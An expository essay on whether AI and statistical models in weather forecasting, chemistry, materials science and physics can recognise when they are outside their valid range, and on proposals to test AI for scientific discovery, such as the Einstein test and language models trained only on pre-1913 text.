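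Lu and colleagues argue this but do not test it. They think prompting alone can't solve the problem, and that models need training on physical reasoning, rewards for its quality and tools that check results against physical principles. Ran and colleagues' results support part of this. A warning in the prompt helped the open models little. Including the correct formula helped a lot, but only a user who already knows the formula can supply it. However, the frontier models' results on the traps suggest that giving a model time to reason can achieve much of what Lu and colleagues expect from specialized training. Where training is still necessary, the choice of reward matters, because a model rewarded only for its final answers can become more accurate while getting worse at judging whether someone else's formula applies.

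## Do scientific prediction models fail, or warn, outside their training range?

Language models often misjudge whether a formula applies, but they have at least trained on text about its limits. A network trained only on scientific measurements has no such text to learn from, yet it still returns a number for cases outside its training range. Its user needs to know whether to trust that number.

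A network may safely cross a physical boundary if its training data cover both sides, so crossing a boundary is different from leaving the training range. Weather forecasting is a good place to study this difference because forecasters check their predictions every day and can compare AI models with physics-based ones.

### Copies that agree on a wrong answer

Suppose several research groups each measure the kinetic energies of 1,000 bodies moving at up to 0.01c, with 1% error in each measurement, and fit the formula E = av² to their own data. At 0.9c, their formulas all predict a kinetic energy of about 0.405mc², with differences only in the fourth decimal place. The true value is 1.294mc², so all the predictions are about 69% too low.

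Disagreement between retrained copies of a model can be a sign of unfamiliar inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues note. Here, it suggests an error of about 0.0001, but the real error is about 7,000 times larger. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (2020) describes a standard result that explains this:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The bias is the error in the average prediction of many copies, the variance measures how much the copies differ, and the noise is random error in the measurements. Comparing the copies therefore reveals only the variance, which in this example is about 0.00000002, while the squared bias is 0.79.

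The copies would disagree more if each group instead fitted a formula with a second term, E = av² + bv⁴. Measurements of slow bodies barely constrain b, so its fitted value would depend mostly on random errors. At 0.9c, the predictions would average about 0.65 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and roughly two in five groups would predict a negative energy. Most of these predictions would be less accurate than the simpler formula's 0.405, but the groups could tell from the disagreement not to use them.

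Another check measures how far a new case is from the training data. It would flag 0.9c, which is 90 times the highest training speed, but it would also flag 0.05c, where the simple formula is off by only 0.2%. A developer could instead train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The formula and the measurements differ by about 1% at every speed in the slow-body data, so the second model would probably predict an error of about 1% at 0.9c too.

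### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move. An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

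In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model could forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early model that needs relatively little computing power to train. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at the centre, so the researchers removed every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data from 1979 to 2015, including nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest of the five categories.

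For comparison, the researchers trained FourCastNet on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept. They trained five copies of the model on each version of the data and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

The copies trained on strong cyclones forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. In forecasts from the copies trained without such cyclones, pressure barely went below 980 hectopascals, while in the real storms it fell below 970. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken.

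For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from the five copies kept the pressure above 980 hectopascals, so disagreement among them would not have revealed the problem. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it either, because these copies did about as well as the others on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones.

Checking how far the inputs were from the training data would have caught some of these forecasts. When a cyclone was already very strong at the start of the forecast, its pressure was lower than any in the tropical training data. But the check would have needed to include latitude as well as pressure, because the data still included many storms below 988 hectopascals outside the tropics. It would have missed the forecasts that began a day before a cyclone became strong, because their inputs were within the training range.

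This was a failure inside one physical regime. Weak and strong tropical cyclones both get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Storms in the middle latitudes get theirs mainly from the contrast between warm and cold air, and the forces in them balance differently. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

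where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration due to gravity and Z the height of a surface of equal pressure. The left side is the inward push of the pressure. On the right, V²/r is the centrifugal term and fV comes from the Earth's rotation, with f depending on latitude. The controlling ratio is V/(fr). For a wind of 50 metres a second, 50 kilometres from the centre of a cyclone at 15° latitude, it is about 26, so the rotation term hardly matters. For a wind of 20 metres a second, 500 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 45°, it is about 0.4, so both terms matter.

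A given pressure therefore goes with different winds in the two kinds of storm, which helps explain why training on strong midlatitude storms did not improve FourCastNet's forecasts of strong tropical ones. But even the copies trained on all the data failed to reproduce this balance within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre. They forecast the pressure fairly well without having learned the physical relationship between pressure and wind.

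### Learning from storms elsewhere

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data, one ocean at a time. Copies trained without those in the western Pacific still predicted that every cyclone tested there would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. On 3 of the 13 cyclones, they did about as well as the copies trained on all the data. The result was similar for the North Atlantic. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs contain clues to location, so the network could have learned that cyclones in one ocean stay weak.

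Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined a real case of this kind. On 16 April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

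The training data contained similar storms with at least as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast had relied on them, the researchers continued its training on data in which they capped the rainfall from these storms at 30 mm in 12 hours. The retrained model forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, though it still predicted the winds and pressures well. The researchers call learning from similar events in other places "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker events.

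The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data paired the conditions that produce heavy rain with a false total of 30 mm, and the network may have learned that false total. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing samples instead of changing them.

AI models can also do badly on rare events inside their training range. GraphCast forecast between 30 and 60 mm for five storms that each dropped more than 90 mm in 12 hours, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them when a cyclone made a rare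 sudden turn.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness worldwide. They collected cases from 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. Counting each grid cell and time separately, they found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

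Most of the AI models predicted temperature better overall than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But HRES did better on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so comparing them with each other may give little warning that a forecast is wrong.

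Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the ranking depends on how the forecasts are scored. The lead researcher of the previous study is a co-author. The table shows their results for heat records in 2022.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
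| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it also predicted many that didn't occur. It does best on a score that ignores these false alarms by counting only the days when a record fell. On a score that penalizes false alarms more than misses, it does worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how often they predict them.

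The AI models may predict few records because they are usually trained to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, which is below the record even though the record has a 50% chance of being broken. HRES calculates a single possible outcome instead of an average.

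This explains the missed records better than it explains why HRES had smaller errors on record days. If the temperature reaches 42°C, a forecast of the average, 39°C, is off by 3 degrees, for a squared error of 9. A forecast that picked 36°C or 42°C at random would have an average squared error of 18. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. For heat, its tendency to predict too many records probably helped. But it predicted about the right number of cold and wind records, so the AI models may also have extrapolated poorly.

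### Forecasts with probabilities

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by producing many possible outcomes, called members. If 10 of 50 members break a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble that was statistically corrected using its past errors.

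| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The first column of results covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the second covers three days ahead. A value near 1 in the last column means the predicted probabilities were about right on average. The AI ensembles therefore gave realistic warnings of temperatures higher than any recorded for the same place and month between 1979 and 2017.

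The size of the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble depends on the data used to check the forecasts. When the researchers used weather stations instead of the ECMWF's own estimate of conditions, 50–52% of records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, while 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records at midnight Universal Time, and the AI ensembles gave better ones at noon.

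A local record may also be within an AI model's training range as a whole. The temperatures that broke London's record in July 2022 are common in hotter countries, and an AI model may be able to learn from those places, as GraphCast did for Dubai. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

Tests on recent cyclones are also mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, which combines four separately trained networks with learned random variations. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of its ensemble did not match its errors. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained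 partly on a database of past cyclones, predicted both position and intensity better than leading operational models. None of these tests withheld strong storms from training, so they don't show whether newer models would avoid FourCastNet's failure.

### Tuned approximations in physics-based models

Physics-based models also contain approximations fitted to data, which can fail in new conditions. Their grid cells are several kilometres wide, too large to represent individual gusts or most clouds. Modellers therefore use formulas for the average effects of these processes and tune the constants to match observations.

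A formula for the wind's drag on the sea fails outside the range of the measurements behind it. Measurements at wind speeds between 11 and 25 metres a second fit a drag coefficient of about 0.001 × (0.49 + 0.065U), where U is the wind speed. At 50 metres a second, this formula gives 0.0037. In 2003, researchers who had dropped instruments into hurricanes reported that the coefficient stops rising at about 33 metres a second, where it is about 0.002 to 0.0025. A physics-based model that used the formula for hurricanes would slow their winds too much.

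The physics-based ensemble can also be overconfident. Wessel and colleagues report that during the London heatwave, the temperature was higher than any of its members had forecast 36 or 12 hours ahead. The statistical correction greatly reduced such misses over the whole year, but it made the ensemble predict records too often.

Modellers know which parts of a physics-based model they tuned and what data they used. They can say, for example, that a drag formula was fitted to data from winds of up to 25 metres a second, while the equations for the conservation of mass and energy need no new tuning for a stronger storm. Nobody can yet sort a weather network's weights into those that hold only within the range of the training data and those that also hold outside it.

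### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and they have formal rules for stating where such a model applies. In 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for using these models in regulation. One of them requires "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the kinds of molecule for which the model should give reliable predictions.

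The simplest domain is a range for each input, such as molecular weight. This can miss gaps in the data. If the training molecules are either small and soluble in water or large and insoluble, a large soluble one passes the check although the data contain nothing like it. Chemists can instead measure how similar a new molecule is to the closest ones in the training data, or calculate its leverage:

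h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the molecule's inputs and X is the table of inputs for the training molecules. Leverage is high when an input, or the combination of inputs, is unusual. A common rule flags a molecule if its leverage h exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted constants and n is the number of training molecules.

For the kinetic-energy formula E = av², the leverage of a speed v is v⁴ divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the training speeds. With 1,000 training speeds spread evenly up to 0.01c, the rule flags every speed above about 0.0088c. So it correctly flags 0.9c, but it also flags speeds between 0.0088c and 0.115c, where Newton's formula is accurate to within 1%.

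Prediction errors tend to grow with distance from the training data, but similar molecules can behave very differently. Fluoroacetic acid is the acid in vinegar with one hydrogen atom replaced by fluorine. It is extremely poisonous because the body turns it into a substance that blocks energy production in cells. A model trained on harmless small acids might predict that it is harmless too. Someone who knew the mechanism would not make this mistake. Another of the OECD's principles asks for a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

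### Error bars in materials science

Researchers who predict the properties of materials have tried to test warnings of unreliable predictions against actual errors. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses a second model to predict whether the first is reliable for a new material. In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) look for groups of materials with unusually large errors, since a model's accuracy can vary between groups.

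*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) tested warnings on models of 33 properties, such as how well a material conducts lithium. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree predicts an average of values from its training data, so a forest can't predict above the largest value in the data. A forest trained on the kinetic energies of bodies moving at up to 0.01c would predict at most about 0.00005 mc² at 0.9c, and its trees would largely agree.

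The researchers therefore combined error bars based on how much the trees' predictions varied with a measure of each material's distance from the training data. For almost all the properties, the distance helped identify both materials with large prediction errors and those with inaccurate error bars. The error bars became less accurate as the distance increased.

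## Can a system find where an accepted theory breaks down?

In the experiments so far, somebody already knew the right answer or could soon check it, as weather forecasters can. Finding an unknown point where an accepted theory fails is harder, because the theory fits nearly all the existing data and nobody has yet written down its replacement. A system looking for one has to choose measurements that could expose an error, then decide whether a misfit comes from the theory or from something else.

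### How many measurements it takes

Rival theories often agree closely under the conditions that people have measured. Nee and colleagues calculate how much harder this makes it to tell them apart. In their example, an experimenter sets a control x anywhere from 0.02 to 1 and measures a response. Under one mechanism, the response is x. Under the other, it is x/(1 + x), which levels off as x grows. For small x,

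x/(1 + x) = x − x² + x³ − …

so the two mechanisms first differ in the x² term. The exact difference is

Δ = x²/(1 + x)

This is 0.5 at x = 1 but only about 0.0024 at x = 0.05, which is 210 times smaller.

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. Averaging n measurements reduces the error to σ/√n, so detecting a difference 210 times smaller takes 210², or 44,100, times as many measurements. Nee and colleagues start from equal odds and require a 95% chance of ending up at least 95% confident in the right mechanism. The number of measurements is then

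n = (σ/Δ)² × [z + √(z² + 2L)]²

where z = 1.645 is the point that a bell curve exceeds 5% of the time, and L = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The second factor is about 20.9. After rounding up, the experimenter needs 8 measurements at x = 1 and 332,510 at x = 0.05.

In general, if two mechanisms first differ at order k, the number of measurements needed to tell them apart grows as x^(−2k) as x shrinks. Here k is 2, so halving a small x multiplies the number by about 16. The same scaling applies to kinetic energy, where Newton's formula and Einstein's differ by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)². If each measurement has a 1% error, distinguishing the two formulas takes about 37 measurements at 0.1c and about 370,000 at 0.01c.

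The choice of measurements therefore matters a great deal. In simulations with only eight measurements, an experimenter who always set x to 1 reached a confident and correct answer 97.2% of the time. One who spread the measurements evenly over the range succeeded 43.6% of the time. One who spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts more measurements at low x, succeeded 7.8% of the time.

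A discoverer has a harder task, because calculating Δ requires knowing both mechanisms, and the discoverer doesn't yet know the alternative. Testing a theory under extreme conditions is sensible, but there are several extremes to choose from. Newton's mechanics fails at high speeds, while astronomers who want to change his law of gravity think it fails where gravity is very weak.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the instrument always reads 0.0024 too low, measurements at x = 0.05 will point to the wrong mechanism however often the experimenter repeats them. Sometimes a small effect builds up over time and becomes easier to detect, as it does in Mercury's orbit.

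### Misfits with more than one explanation

Even a clear misfit may not show that a theory is wrong. In 1887, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. That year, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths and recombined it. The Earth's motion through the ether should have changed the two travel times by different amounts, but the experiment didn't show the expected effect.

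According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. At the speed of the Earth around the Sun, they would need to shrink by only about five parts in a billion.

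Lorentz's shrinkage and Einstein's special relativity predict the same result for this experiment (Δ is zero in the formula above), so repeating it could never tell them apart. An experiment with paths of unequal length could distinguish relativity from shrinkage alone, but nobody published one until 1932. By 1904 Lorentz had extended his theory, and its predictions matched those of relativity. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it needed no ether, not because a measurement had ruled out Lorentz's.

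### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to test machines on discovery without waiting for a new theory. He raised the idea in a 2025 interview with Time magazine and returned to it in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on knowledge from before about 1911 and see whether it reached general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

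One advantage is that experimenters could check its predictions against observations it had never seen. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes explaining a known result from predicting a new one. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds for decades before Einstein explained them. But he predicted how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun before Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues measured it during the eclipse of 1919. For light that just grazes the Sun, general relativity gives an angle of

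4Gm/(c²R)

where R is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres. With Gm/c² at 1.477 kilometres, this is 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein's own calculation of 1911 gave about half as much. A system whose training data included that paper would have read the wrong value, and could get the right one only by going beyond its sources.

In another respect, the date makes the test easier. Einstein had already published what he later called the happiest thought of his life, the equivalence principle, which holds that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A system trained on his papers would not have to come up with it.

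Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld published a similar proposal, *The Einstein Test*, in January 2025. In their later version, the test isn't tied to one theory. A committee picks a breakthrough that the system's developers don't know about in advance, and gives the system the knowledge available before that breakthrough. The system can ask for the results of any experiment that was possible at the time. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. A system that passes could then try to make new discoveries from everything known today.

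The examiners also give the system some initial guidance about the unsolved problem, which is hard to do without giving hints. For example, one suggested question asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This would give away much of special relativity, because nobody had measured time dilation before 1905.

Even neutral guidance reveals that something needs explaining, so the test mainly measures whether the system can replace a theory. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in 2025 that AI models should be tested on whether they challenge what they have learned. He wrote that he had been an excellent student but an average researcher, partly because he found it hard to question what he had been taught.

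A fair test would also include cases where the accepted theory held up. A system that blamed the theory for every mismatch with observations would be right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus, where an undiscovered planet, Neptune, caused the mismatch. Examiners could give a system the observations of Uranus made before astronomers found Neptune in 1846 and see whether it keeps Newton's law.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a method that doesn't require a specially trained model. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology and ask language models to solve them. This makes it harder for a model to recite an answer, but the solution may still be in the training data, and a strong model may recognize the problem without its vocabulary.

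### Zahavy's argument about new hypotheses

A researcher at Google DeepMind expects current language models to fail Hassabis's test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, borrows a division of reasoning into three kinds from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case, such as using Newton's law to calculate where Uranus should be.
- Induction finds a rule that fits many cases, as Kepler did with the positions of Mars.
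- Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result, as Le Verrier did when he inferred an unseen planet from the motion of Uranus.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the data too well. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. Astronomers attributed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no error to learn from.

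Zahavy argues that deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it starts from axioms, and Einstein had to invent those. Einstein did so by imagining what an observer would feel while falling from a roof or accelerating through space in a closed box. Zahavy thinks language models lack the physical experience to do this. He suggests training systems in simulated worlds where they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

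He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might also have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein for two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, where that law should hold.

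Zahavy also thinks a model could notice contradictions between established theories. For example, Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. This concession matters because the contradiction alone shows that Newton's law of gravity must fail somewhere. It also suggests that the failure grows as speeds approach that of light. So a language model might discover that the theory has a boundary, even if Zahavy is right that it couldn't supply the replacement.

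Zahavy's claim that the data contained no error signal is too strong. Astronomers around 1900 knew the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion to within a few arcseconds, so the 43 arcseconds were far more than measurement error. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew in 1915 that his draft theory failed to explain them. A network trained to reduce its average error over all the planets might neglect such a small effect, but a program that checked each planet separately would find it.

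That program still couldn't determine whether to add a planet or change the law. Zahavy expects a system that looks for compact descriptions to add the planet, and at first it probably would. But that explanation requires choosing Vulcan's mass and distance to fit the observations, whereas general relativity gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable number. The compression argument could therefore favour relativity once somebody had proposed it, but it doesn't explain how a system would come to propose it.

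Physical sensation may not be necessary for that step. In the 1960s Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg showed that one can reach Einstein's equations by another route. They assumed that a certain kind of massless particle carries gravity, much as photons carry electromagnetism, and worked out what consistency with special relativity requires. They didn't need to imagine a falling observer, although they knew which theory they were trying to reach.

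Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, is sympathetic to Zahavy's argument but emphasizes a different part of it, the role of scientists' deep convictions. He calls these convictions "search heuristics" that lead scientists to explanations the data don't suggest. Michael Faraday, for instance, expected separate forces to have an underlying unity because he thought God had created an orderly world. If convictions can guide the search for explanations in this way, developers might be able to give a system similar preferences without giving it a body.

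Models have also improved at one part of abduction. Zahavy says that the ARC-AGI benchmark tests this part, since a solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version. Unlike Einstein, though, a solver doesn't have to imagine the surprising examples, because the puzzles supply them.

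WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that fairly simple AI methods found organizing patterns among dozens of particles, using data from the 1950s and 1960s and no prior knowledge of the mathematics that physicists used at the time. This doesn't show that a system can find where an accepted theory breaks down. In Zahavy's terms it is induction, because the data were plentiful, and the researchers had chosen data they knew contained patterns.

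### Language models trained on old text

Hassabis's test requires a model that has never read about later discoveries. Several groups have trained language models only on old books and papers, though mostly for other purposes.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to testing this in physics. Hla trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts and example conversations. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he then used reinforcement learning on contradictions between old physics and later experiments. The model is given evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and has to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for it.

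This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. The card has no explanation of how he marked the answers, and he chose the training step with the highest score, which tends to inflate the result. The task also gives the model the evidence that contradicts its physics, so the model doesn't have to find where that physics fails. The rewards came from someone who already knew how physics had turned out.

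*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version without it. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the model on which the physics models build was trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. This could matter for one of the test topics, the radiation from hot bodies, because Max Planck published his quantum explanation of it in 1900. According to its model card, a sister model, *GPT-1905*, has knowledge of Planck's early work.

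Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to keep later knowledge out. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps and modern editorial notes. When they trained it to answer questions, they accepted only example answers whose words all came from an old source passage or a short list of common words such as "the". GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from text that modern language models wrote without this restriction.

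To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events from before and after their cutoff dates. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it adds true information beyond what the question contains, even without the right year. The last column shows the models' accuracy, before they were trained to hold conversations, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science (unrelated to ARC-AGI).

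| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

TypewriterLM's 0.6% recall of later events probably understates the leakage, because the model recalls only about a fifth of events from before its training cutoff. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events were in its training data. The true share could be higher, since a model is less likely to recall an event that appeared only once or twice in its training data.

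Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date publications. A journal that began before 1913 can carry its starting date on every volume, so later volumes get through the filter. This is a serious problem for the Einstein test, because scientific journals often run for a century or more. One leaked article on relativity could spoil the result, whereas a few leaked facts about politics would do little harm.

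TypewriterLM also lacks much of what Einstein had. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of its training text, though its books include some science. The text is all in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from published in German. A failure to find general relativity would therefore be weak evidence about language models in general. The science scores also support this conclusion. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%.

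The largest of these models is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they say they plan to build a much larger one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, lists Hassabis's question among the research aims in their report. But talkie can't be used to answer that question, because its training data runs to 1930 and general relativity dates from 1915. Some later information also leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues note that talkie can name the American president of 1936.

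Larger models reason better, but they need more training text, and more text is harder to clean. Better models also recall more of whatever has leaked into that text.

### Worlds with invented laws

Experimenters can avoid leaks by inventing physical laws that no book contains. A system runs experiments in a simulated world and tries to work out the law. Nee and colleagues describe three benchmarks of this kind. NewtonBench changes the laws of physics and the experimental set-up. PhysGym varies how much background information the system gets. DiscoverPhysics uses simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics and scores the accuracy of a system's predictions separately from the quality of its explanation.

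As Nee and colleagues describe them, none of the three measures whether a system finds the conditions under which a law stops holding. They say their own tests add a separate decision about validity. But those tests supply the governing equations, so a system judges a known approximation rather than discovering an unknown one. They suggest extending the tests so that a system chooses its own measurements within a fixed budget and is judged against their formula for how well it could have done.

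A test for boundaries could combine these ideas. Suppose that the force between two bodies in a simulated world is proportional to

(1/r²) × [1 + (r/100)²]

and that the system can measure it at distances r from 1 to 20, with an error of 1%. At r = 1, the inverse-square law is wrong by only one part in 10,000, and exposing the error would take about 210,000 measurements by the formula of Nee and colleagues. At r = 20, the extra term is 4%, and two measurements are enough.

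An examiner could then ask at what distance the extra term reaches 5%. The answer is about 22.4, just outside the range the system can measure. A flexible curve could fit every measurement and still give a poor answer, because the answer depends on how the extra term grows. Some of the simulated worlds should obey the inverse-square law exactly, so a system can't score well by always reporting a failure.

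### Physics without an answer key

Physics benchmarks may soon have little left to measure. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports on a 2026 preprint in which physicists from Yale University and elsewhere checked 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 contained genuine physics errors. Most of the others had been marked wrong because the question, reference answer or marking was faulty. One leading model had scored about 32% on the CritPt benchmark. It scored 94.4% on the 54 problems that passed the check, with up to four attempts at each, although the two scores aren't directly comparable.

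John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He says interesting physics starts earlier, when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports a similar view from the physicist Suvrat Raju, who says current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying. The same article describes an OpenAI model that solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems and exposed subtle errors in some of the experts' solutions.

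AI systems can now also take measurements. According to The News International, the Yale physicist Logan Wright has let Anthropic's Claude control laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collect the results. It can do as much in one night as a person does in a week. Such a system could in principle search for the settings where a theory's predictions fail, but only within the range of its equipment. According to the article, such experiments will probably stay within narrow fields.

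Equipment can't reach some boundaries, such as the one between general relativity and quantum gravity. Physicists have candidate replacements for general relativity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity. Science 2.0 argues that AI could add a better candidate but couldn't settle the question by calculation, because physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose between them.

Such a candidate appeared within days. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint of 25 November by the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who worked on it extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He claims that his theory, which covers gravity in empty space, gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones. He also says it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and reduces to Einstein's equations at low energies.

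Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the project a "publicity stunt". Even if the calculations are right, any successful replacement for general relativity must agree with it at low energies, so this agreement can't show which replacement is true.

Measurements under ordinary conditions won't help either. The quantum correction to gravity at the Sun's surface is less than one part in 10⁸⁷. With a 1% error in each measurement, detecting it by the method of Nee and colleagues would take more than 10¹⁷¹ measurements. Physicists, with or without AI, will have to find a place where the effect is larger or a way to let it accumulate.
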